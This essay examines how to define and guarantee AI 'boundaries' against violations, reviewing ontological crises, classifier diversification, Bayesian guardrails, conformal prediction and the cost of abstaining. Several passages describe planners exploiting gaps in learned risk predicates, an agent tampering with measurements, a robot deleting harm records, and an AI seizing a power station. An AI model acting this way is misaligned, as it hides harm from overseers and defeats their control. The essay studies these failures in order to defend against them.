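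A third response is that the world makes some concepts better for prediction than others. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that if we define our basic concepts "against the grain of the world", we should expect to make wrong predictions. Anyone can check a prediction about emeralds by waiting until t and looking, but there may be no later observation that settles whether the prosthesis is inside its owner's boundary. People can watch a thousand prosthetic arms being hijacked without learning that the arms were inside their owners' boundaries, unless they have already agreed which observation would show it.

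### When the model itself is replaced

A rule written by hand uses terms that refer to a particular model of the world. If a better model replaces that one, the rule may no longer refer to anything. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. A rule about living skin would have the same problem if the new model contained molecules but no skin.

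One way round the problem is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, since its sensors stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the builders care about the world, and perceptions are only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. He proposes a translation instead. A map φ assigns to each state s of the new model a probability distribution over the states o of the old one, and the agent scores the new state by the average of the old scores:

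U_new( s ) = Σ φ( o | s ) · U_old( o )

The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. De Blanc looks for φ and a second map in the opposite direction, so that each model can simulate the other. For instance, the agent could translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back. The result should be as close as possible to the new model's own prediction, and the two models should also predict the same observations. A program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch, measured by KL divergence.

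He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best result from ten runs of the search mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It mapped the new middle square to the old second or third with about equal probability. Only the new right end therefore had value, which agrees with common sense.

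The right end is an easy target because the agent can see when it gets there. If the goal had been to stand in the old third square, the same map would give the new fourth square a score of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. Similarly, something that behaves partly like a person and partly like a tool might get half a boundary, although the map wasn't designed to show whether that makes moral sense. The method also relies on predictions, so it might match an upload with a person because the upload talks like one, and do the same for a chatbot that produces the same words.

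De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. Even with five squares, the search found several different local optima. In davidad's plan, people could translate the boundary by hand whenever they approve a revised world model. This works as long as they can read the new model, but de Blanc notes that they may not be able to read one the agent has learned from experience.

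### Extending a concept

De Blanc ends with a variant of his problem, in which people assign values to only some states of a single model and the agent generalises to the rest. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has worked on a similar task, called concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, defines it as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal defined in one context and extend it safely to a more general one. Armstrong and his co-authors want it to solve "model splintering", which happens when concepts shift as the world changes.

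AXRP's episode *18* (2022), a podcast interview with Armstrong, uses the examples of recognising a hot dog in a new combination of sausage and bread, and of extending the concept of mass to special relativity. The second example resembles the two rules. In relativity, physicists can define an object's mass as the value measured at rest or as a quantity that grows with its speed. For an airliner at 250 metres per second, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, which is too little for ordinary weighing to detect. At 90% of the speed of light, they differ by a factor of 2.3. Experiments show how objects behave at high speeds, but they did not force physicists to reserve the word "mass" for the value measured at rest, as most now do.

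To extend a boundary in this way, engineers could add training cases on which the rules differ. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies this kind of training for AI agents. It assumes that once developers have identified the distinguishing cases, they can train on them, perhaps in a simulator, with a reliable reward that favours the true goal. An engineer can easily simulate a hijacked prosthesis, but she must first think of the case and know how to classify it.

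One way to find such cases is to ask people about those on which the classifier is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that this fails when the classifier has learned a feature that only happens to accompany the right answer. Its uncertainty then depends on the same feature, so it can be wrong and highly confident. A classifier that has learned the skin rule would detect no skin on the prosthesis and classify the case as no crossing with high confidence, so people would not be asked about it.

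### Training several classifiers and letting a person choose

Training several classifiers can reveal an ambiguity that would go unnoticed with only one. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains a network with two outputs, called heads, that must both label the training data correctly. On a second, unlabelled set of examples, it also pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence. It aims for independence rather than total disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite answer to the other would be relying on the same feature. The method then obtains labels for a few of the examples on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head that got more of them right.

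Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. They altered the training data so that every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. In that data, the bird and the background predicted the label equally well. The unlabelled photographs contained all four combinations of bird and background. The figures below are each method's accuracy on its worst combination.

| Method | Worst-combination accuracy (%) |
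|---|---|
| Two networks trained independently | 34.8 |
| The same, keeping the better one after seeing a few labels | 36.0 |
| DivDis | 82.4 |

Choosing between two independent networks hardly helped, presumably because both had learned the background. DivDis used 16 labels by default, and even with four it outperformed two other methods that used 128.

This is evidence about boundaries only by analogy, and the analogy is weakest for unforeseen entities. The method already had access to unlabelled photographs of waterbirds over land before anyone queried it about them. To apply it to uploads, engineers would need examples of uploads, or of something else that distinguishes between the rules in the same way. The labels also came from the benchmark. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) used a person in some experiments to compare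 original and altered images and decide whether to add each altered image to the training data. Most of its experiments used a second network instead.

Diversification methods also depend on inductive bias. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined DivDis and a similar method in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data did not suit the method, and by up to 20 when they used the second-best choice of network and pretraining. They could choose unlabelled data that made one kind of network succeed and another do no better than guessing, then reverse the result with different data. Training more than two classifiers did not meaningfully improve the results.

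That last finding is a problem for boundaries, because the right rule may not be among the two candidates. If each of the four cases in the first table needs a yes or a no, there are 16 possible sets of verdicts, and two heads can cover only two of them. Most people would surely object to someone stabbing a paralysed leg, and many would object to someone hijacking a prosthesis. Neither the skin rule nor the control rule would satisfy anyone who objects to both. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) keeps many heads and uses a few labels to give more weight to the heads that fit them. The result can be a compromise between heads, but each verdict must still be one that at least some of them give.

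In a 2025 follow-up, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues point out that DivDis works best when the two concepts are unrelated in the new data. Their method, ACE, instead has the user set a minimum rate of disagreement. It finds the examples on which the heads already disagree most, up to that rate, and trains the heads to disagree confidently on those examples. Aligned AI, where Armstrong works, partly funded the research, and a patent is pending.

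Daniels and colleagues ran ACE on the original bird photographs, whose training set includes some birds over the wrong background. With the minimum rate at 50%, its worst-combination accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 67.7% for DivDis and 51.1% for ordinary training. Its second head identified the background correctly 90.7% of the time, compared with 72.9% for DivDis, so a person choosing between the heads would have had a clearer choice. But with the rate at 10%, worst-combination accuracy fell to 53.9%, so somebody must estimate how often the rules will disagree about entities nobody has met. Daniels and colleagues suggest a way to infer the rate from unlabelled data, but they chose its threshold knowing the test results.

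They also tried ACE on a problem like that of the secretly edited calendar. In the trusted data, measurements always match what happened, while in the rest an AI agent may have tampered with them to hide a bad outcome. Without using the untrusted measurements, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method on one benchmark and beat several others on the second. It did rely on a fact the researchers supplied, that the agent never tampers when the outcome is good. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may learn to disagree about an unrelated feature, in which case a person would be choosing between two irrelevant rules.

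### Writing the rule by hand does not avoid the choice

People who write a boundary by hand face the same cases. Evan Miyazono, the reader who asked davidad about toxins, also asks when a foetus or baby gets its own boundary. A foetus has living skin well before birth, but it lies inside its mother's, so whoever writes the skin rule must decide whether one boundary can contain another. The control rule gives a foetus very little, but it gives a newborn little too, because a newborn's decisions do not govern much. Even if the rules leave the question out, a surgical robot operating on a pregnant patient will act as if the foetus either has its own boundary or does not.

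He asks whether euthanasia is always a violation if bodily boundaries are based on the continuation of life. Under that definition, even a patient's request to die could not make her death a mere crossing. Under the control rule, she decides what happens to her body, so helping her die might respect her boundary even though it destroys the agent whose boundary it is. Both definitions are clear, but a drafter who chooses between them takes a side in a dispute that countries have settled differently.

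Miyazono thinks some boundaries have no single intuitive location. One could use the theory to formalise property rights or a town's sovereignty, but those boundaries depend on culture, local law and custom, and they "vary wildly". He sees an advantage in admitting this, because developers could then build systems that match the boundaries the law already protects. He also guesses that boundaries that emerge without such choices may be enough for preserving life. His own questions about the foetus and euthanasia make that doubtful at the beginning and end of life, though more plausible in between.

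Adopting the law's boundaries would settle many disputes over land and bank accounts. It would help less with uploaded minds, because legislators have had no reason to write rules for them. A written specification can at least include a clause for unforeseen cases, such as "if no other clause applies, stop and ask". A system that uses several classifiers can do something similar by stopping when they disagree.

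### Discovering an answer and deciding on one

Whoever receives the question then has to know what kind of answer it needs. In the bird experiment, every photograph had a correct label that an expert could look up, but cases at the edge of a boundary usually require someone to establish facts and also make a decision.

| Case | What an investigation could discover | What people would have to decide |
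|---|---|---|
| Networked prosthesis | Whether strangers' commands can reach its motors | Whether it counts as part of her or as her property |
| Uploaded mind | How much influence bypasses its normal inputs | Whether a mind without a body has a claim to protection |
| Two identical copies | When their decisions begin to differ | Whether to protect them as one agent or two |
| Company | Which accounts and machines it controls | Whether to protect it for its own sake |
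| Foetus | When it begins to respond to its surroundings | When it gains a boundary |
| Toxin | What share of people each dose injures | How small a risk of injury is acceptable |

Suppose experiments show that one dose of a sedative impairs one person in 1,000, two doses impair one in 50, and four impair half. An AI system could help measure this dose-response curve more accurately, but even a perfectly accurate curve would not establish the dose at which a violation begins.

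The division is not always this clear. Whether an upload deserves protection may depend on whether it has experiences, which may be something nobody knows how to check. The essay *building ais that do human like philosophy* considers it plausible that in many unfamiliar cases there is no objectively correct way to extend a concept. It adds that good philosophy sometimes also revises existing practice, as when someone who thought eating meat was fine later decides that it is wrong. After thinking about uploads, people might likewise conclude that skin never mattered, and change their verdict on the pacemaker too.

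Engineers can investigate questions of fact by running experiments, collecting data and using AI systems to interpret the results. When a question requires people to make a decision, 16 more labels will only record the preferences of those who supplied them. An AI system that states where an upload's boundary lies may have made the decision itself and presented it as a finding. The specification should name who decides, and the system needs some way to behave until they do.

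### The cost of caution

The obvious interim precaution is to treat a doubtful entity as if it had a boundary. The care robot's engineers did this when they protected anything that scored above 0.05 on PERSON. The robot occasionally mistook a coat for a person, but this did little harm. Deleting an upload that was a person would be a killing, which is far worse than wasting some electricity to preserve one that was not.

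Unlike a coat, a program can be copied in order to obstruct a robot. Suppose a hospital needs to shut down a server to repair a fault that has a 1% chance of killing a patient. Shutting it down would destroy a program that has a 0.1% chance of deserving protection. The repair would prevent 0.01 expected deaths and cause 0.001, so a rule that minimises expected deaths allows it. If somebody has put 11 copies of the program on the server, the repair would cause 0.011 expected deaths, and the rule forbids it. Counting identical copies as one agent would prevent this only until someone made each copy slightly different. If the specification instead forbids violating the boundary of anything whose chance of deserving protection is above a cutoff, one such program is enough to block the repair.

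The control rule makes this worse because it expands an agent's boundary as the agent gains control of more things. If an AI system seized a power station, the station would fall inside the system's boundary, and engineers who tried to take it back would be violating that boundary. To prevent this, a drafter has to distinguish legitimately acquired control from seized control, which again depends on the law and custom that Miyazono describes.

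A narrower precaution could forbid only irreversible actions. The hospital could pause and save the programs, then repair the server, which would give people time to decide what the programs are. Pausing still counts as a crossing under the control rule, but the programs could resume exactly where they stopped. A foetus or a dying patient can't be paused and saved in this way, and a saved program is safe only as long as someone keeps the file.

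A specification could also give undisputed persons priority whenever their boundaries conflict with those of doubtful entities. This rule would allow the repair no matter how many copies there were. But it would depend heavily on who counts as undisputed, and people have been terribly wrong about that before, as slavery shows.

The remaining option is to forbid the system to create doubtful entities until people have decided how to treat them. This removes the system's incentive to manufacture claims. It also stops a planner that wants minds it can use freely from designing them to score 0.049 on PERSON, just below the cutoff. But the ban needs a recogniser to detect when the system is about to build a doubtful entity, and the recogniser's data, like the boundary's, has no examples of kinds of mind that nobody has seen. The ban also does not bind anyone else, so a rival company could still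 fill a server with programs and challenge the hospital to switch it off.

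## What a guarantee covers when the boundary was learned

A verifier can produce a valid proof from a specification that is wrong, for example about uploads or sedated patients. If a learned predicate decides what counts as a violation, the proof bounds how often the predicate will report one, which may differ from how often the people around the robot experience a real one.

To relate the two, consider a plan that runs once. The predicate either reports a real violation or misses it, so

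P( violation ) = P( violation and report ) + P( violation and no report )

The predicate may also raise false alarms, so P( report ) is at least as large as P( violation and report ). Therefore

P( violation ) ≤ P( report ) + P( violation and no report )

A proof bounds only P(report), the probability that the predicate reports a violation, and the bound is only as reliable as the world model is accurate. A predicate that never reports a violation would let every plan pass and miss every violation. If it always reported one, it would miss none, but no plan could pass.

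Engineers can test the predicate to estimate how many violations it misses, but the estimate depends on which plans they test. In the earlier selection example, a plan drawn at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a missed violation. Together with a proof that limits reported violations to one in a million, this suggests a total risk of about 0.01%. But after a search of 10,000 plans, the chosen plan has a 63% chance of being a missed violation, so the total risk is also about 63%. Tightening the proof to one in a billion would lower that total by less than 0.0001 percentage points.

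The engineers would therefore have to run the whole search many times and check the chosen plans with a method more reliable than the predicate. To be 95% confident that fewer than one chosen plan in 1,000 is a violation the predicate missed, they would need to check about 3,000 such plans and find no violations. They would have to start again whenever the planner became stronger, and they would still miss violations that people can't see.

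### Acting on the most worrying plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to bound the probability of real harm without relying on a single learned predicate. They consider many theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If they average the theories' predictions, the other theories can outweigh the correct one when it predicts harm. If they use the highest prediction of harm, they never underestimate the danger, but one implausible theory can block every action. They compromise by weighting each theory by its posterior probability, which is its probability given the data so far.

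Suppose a care robot proposes to lift a drowsy man who signed a consent form yesterday, and it has three theories about whether lifting him would violate his boundary.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of a violation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's signature still counts | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| One person in five would now object | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| Consent requires him to be fully awake | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

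The average prediction is the sum of the products, about 0.028. The cautious rule picks the theory with the largest product, which here is the one about people who would now object, and uses its prediction of 0.2. If the robot may accept a risk of up to 5%, it would lift the man under the average but not under the cautious rule.

If consent does require him to be awake, the real probability is 0.9 and the cautious estimate is far too low. The guarantee holds only once there is enough data for the true theory to have the highest posterior. After that, the theory the rule picks has a posterior no higher than the true theory's, but its posterior times its predicted probability of harm is at least as large, so it must predict at least as much harm.

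The estimate can become safe earlier. In the example, evidence more than twice as probable under the theory about being awake as under the theory about people who would object is enough to change the rule's choice. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, which depends on how much the theories' predictions about the robot's observations differ. Suppose the leading theory predicts complaints after 1% of lifts, and the true theory predicts them after 2%. If the odds start at 90 to 1 against the true theory, overcoming them takes about 1,150 lifts on average.

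The result assumes that the true theory is on the list and has a probability above zero before any data arrives. It also assumes that the observations are independent samples from one unchanging source, and that no two theories predict exactly the same distribution of observations. Bengio and colleagues show that the result can fail if the true theory starts with zero probability. If a coin is fair but the only two theories considered are that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time, the posterior never stops swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

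A boundary learner could easily break the last assumption too, because the skin rule and the control rule may match on everything anyone has observed and differ only in what counts as a violation.

### When the observations depend on the robot

A robot's choices affect what it sees next, so its observations are not independent samples. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, however long the robot runs. A guardrail can therefore keep every theory that is not too improbable and use the highest harm any of them predicts.

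More precisely, it ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If

α < δ × ( prior of the true theory )

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always among those kept, and the real probability of harm is never above the guardrail's estimate.

In the example of the drowsy man, suppose the theory about being awake is true and had a prior of 0.1. For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, α must be below 0.005. At α = 0.004, the guardrail keeps all three theories and estimates the risk at 0.9. At α = 0.05, it drops the true theory and estimates the risk at 0.2.

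This result holds even if the theories predict the same observations. A robot that could not distinguish the skin rule from the control rule by observation could keep both, and it would refuse to take over a patient's prosthesis because one of them forbids it.

The bound also holds for every possible action at once, so the planner's search does not weaken it. If the guardrail has kept the true theory and passes only actions with an estimated risk of at most 1%, the best action that passes has a real risk of at most 1%, no matter how many actions the planner considered.

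But the engineers must choose α without knowing which theory is true or what its prior was. If they started with a million equally probable theories, a 95% guarantee would require an α below 0.00000005. The guardrail would then keep almost any theory that the data had not practically ruled out, and a single far-fetched one could block an action. Bengio and colleagues also say that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

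In practice a neural network would have to estimate these quantities, and the theorem would not cover its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. If it has, the planner's search again favours violations that the estimator misses.

### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are randomly on or off, and a hidden list determines which features raise the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its active features in that list, and actual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent initially treats all 1,024 possible lists as equally probable and learns from the rewards. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes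 and the episode ends. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

The researchers compared their two cautious guardrails with one that used the average prediction and one that had the true list, which the others lacked. Each guardrail rejected any action whose estimated probability of an explosion was above a limit C. The results were averages over 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each.

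Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions at C = 0.1. If every action has a 10% risk, the risk over a full episode is

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93

C would have to be about 0.0004 to keep the risk for an episode at 1%. Even a limit that seems strict for one action can allow a high total risk when a robot acts all day.

The guardrail that keeps a set of theories rarely rejected anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost all actions, even when C was large, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as the guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail that picks the largest product was about as conservative as the one with a low α, though its assumptions did not hold here.

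A 95% guarantee in this experiment requires α below about 0.00005, because each list has a prior of 1/1,024. At values that small, the guardrail permits almost nothing. At larger values, the estimates were still too high more often than the theory requires, but the overestimates came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

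### Tampering with the record of harm

The robot learns about harm from records, and it may be able to change them. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories, one in which harm counts when it happens and another in which it counts when the records show it. The theories otherwise make the same predictions, so as long as the records are accurate, no amount of data changes the odds between them.

Suppose the robot bruises a patient and deletes the entry. The probability that an entry would appear was 99% under the theory of actual harm and 1% under the theory of recorded harm, which allows for the deletion. The missing entry shifts the odds by 99 to 1 against the theory of actual harm, and a second deletion brings the shift to 9,801 to 1, so the robot learns from its own tampering that unrecorded harm doesn't count.

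A guardrail with a small enough α will probably keep both theories until the first error in the records. If the theory of actual harm treats tampering as harmful in itself, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This protects a system whose initial records are accurate, but records of boundary violations are incomplete from the start, since people don't report calendar edits they never noticed. The theory of recorded harm may then be the more probable of the two before the robot has done anything.

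A guardrail can also miss violations because its predictor has developed goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a follow-up on a system called Scientist AI, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor to approximate the posterior without ever rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. To cause serious harm, a predictor used in a guardrail would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are rare and that nothing in the training favours them, and they derive a bound on the probability that training produces one.

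The bound is relative to the posterior, not the truth. The paper leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards, and it excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The guarantee therefore covers a predictor that conceals violations, but not one whose data included nothing like an upload. The designers must also define harm, and according to the paper, a definition that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

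### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that makes no assumption about the true theory. It turns a model's output into a set of possible answers and guarantees that

P( the set contains the correct answer ) ≥ 1 − m

where m is an error rate that the user chooses. The model can be a poor one, in which case the sets will be large. As *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) explains, the idea is that the model's errors on new cases come from the same distribution as its errors on calibration data, labelled cases that engineers held back from training.

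Suppose engineers have 999 recorded violations that they did not use to train the classifier. The classifier scores each one by how much it resembles a violation. The engineers set the cutoff at the tenth-lowest score and treat any plan that scores at or above it as a violation. A new violation's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions among the old ones, and ten of those positions are below the cutoff, so the classifier misses it with probability 10/1,000, or 1%.

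This requires the new violation to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that all orders in which the 1,000 could have arrived are equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, but a planner's choices are not, because the planner keeps a violating plan only if the plan's score is below the cutoff. The classifier in the selection example, which missed one violation in 100, could have had a valid conformal guarantee.

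*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) studies a version of this problem in which researchers choose new cases using a model fitted to old data. Conformal methods can allow for the shift if the researchers know how the cases were selected. According to *Is novelty predictable?*, the resulting prediction sets depend on the selection method and grow as the new cases move away from the data, whereas a Bayesian posterior does not depend on the selection method. A boundary's designers therefore have to know either how the planner searches or that their list of theories includes the true one.

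Even a corrected guarantee fails if engineers use it to decide which planner to deploy. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, explain that picking the most ambitious policy that still looks safe favours policies whose estimated risk is too low. Their remedy starts from a policy already known to be safe and limits how much more often the new policy may take any action:

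limited policy ∝ min( new policy, β × safe policy )

The method raises β step by step from its safest value. At each step, it estimates the risk from the safe policy's past cases, giving more weight to those the limited policy would produce more often. It stops before the estimate exceeds the user's limit. The average risk is then at most that limit plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one past case were replaced by another.

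This kind of limit restrains rare actions, but a limit on KL divergence may not. Suppose the safe policy chooses a plan with a missed violation once in 10,000 times, and the limited policy can take no action more than 20 times as often as the safe policy does. The limited policy then chooses such plans at most 0.2% of the time, however attractive they are.

In one of Prinster and colleagues' experiments, a small language model designed sequences for a synthetic benchmark that imitates biomolecular design. Without the control, over 80% of its sequences soon broke the benchmark's feasibility rules. Limiting that share to somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Caution can therefore reduce violations without worsening results when the violations are useless anyway, but a plan that violates someone's boundary may work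 very well.

The guarantee is also an average over cases. If 5% of patients are sedated, a classifier could miss 20% of violations against them and none against anyone else, and still have an overall miss rate of 1%. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) offers protection against every shift in a class that engineers specify beforehand. That class could include a move to a ward full of sedated patients, but only if the engineers anticipate it.

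Prinster and colleagues also assume that the system observes its losses, so violations that reviewers never notice remain in the inequality.

### What abstaining costs

All these methods reduce risk by refusing to act in doubtful cases, and the refusals add up quickly. Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless plans and for violations follow bell curves with the same spread, and violations score three standard deviations higher on average. As the cutoff becomes stricter, the classifier blocks more harmless plans.

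| Violations the classifier misses | Harmless plans it blocks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 54% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 76% |
| 1 in a million | 96% |

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of one confidence threshold on their permission model. They counted only its most confident predictions, which left at least a quarter of requests unanswered. If it was exactly a quarter, their accuracy figures imply that for every 1,000 requests, errors fell from 149 to 42 and 250 requests went unanswered, or more than two for each error avoided.

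Better engineering can improve this trade-off but cannot always remove it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers language models that can produce any finite text. It proves that a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a program that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem does not show how often this would matter in practice.

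Engineers could instead adjust the threshold as they learn from mistakes. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a way to do this without assuming exchangeable cases, because its guarantee allows the feedback to be adversarial. Guarantees of this type limit the total error over many rounds, so they permit some mistakes, which may be acceptable for wrong answers but not for killings.

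The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* measures how much an action raises the log-odds of harm, ln( p / (1 − p) ), compared with abstaining. With a threshold of 0.5, it would block an action that raised the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a log-odds increase of 0.69, but allow one that raised the risk from 50% to 60%, an increase of 0.41. This measure assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice, and according to the paper, other situations need a separate analysis. Abstaining can also be dangerous, as when a surgical robot stops halfway through an operation. Designers would have to specify a safe way for the robot to stop, such as closing the wound or handing over to a surgeon.

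The usual fallback is to have a person review the plans the classifier flags. Suppose a hospital's robots propose 1,000 plans a day, ten of which are violations, and the classifier misses one violation in 10,000. According to the table, reviewers would receive about 756 harmless plans a day along with the ten violations. If they wrongly approve 5% of the violations they see, they let one through about every two days, while the classifier misses one about every three years. A stricter classifier would barely change the total number of violations that get through and would give reviewers even more harmless plans to read.
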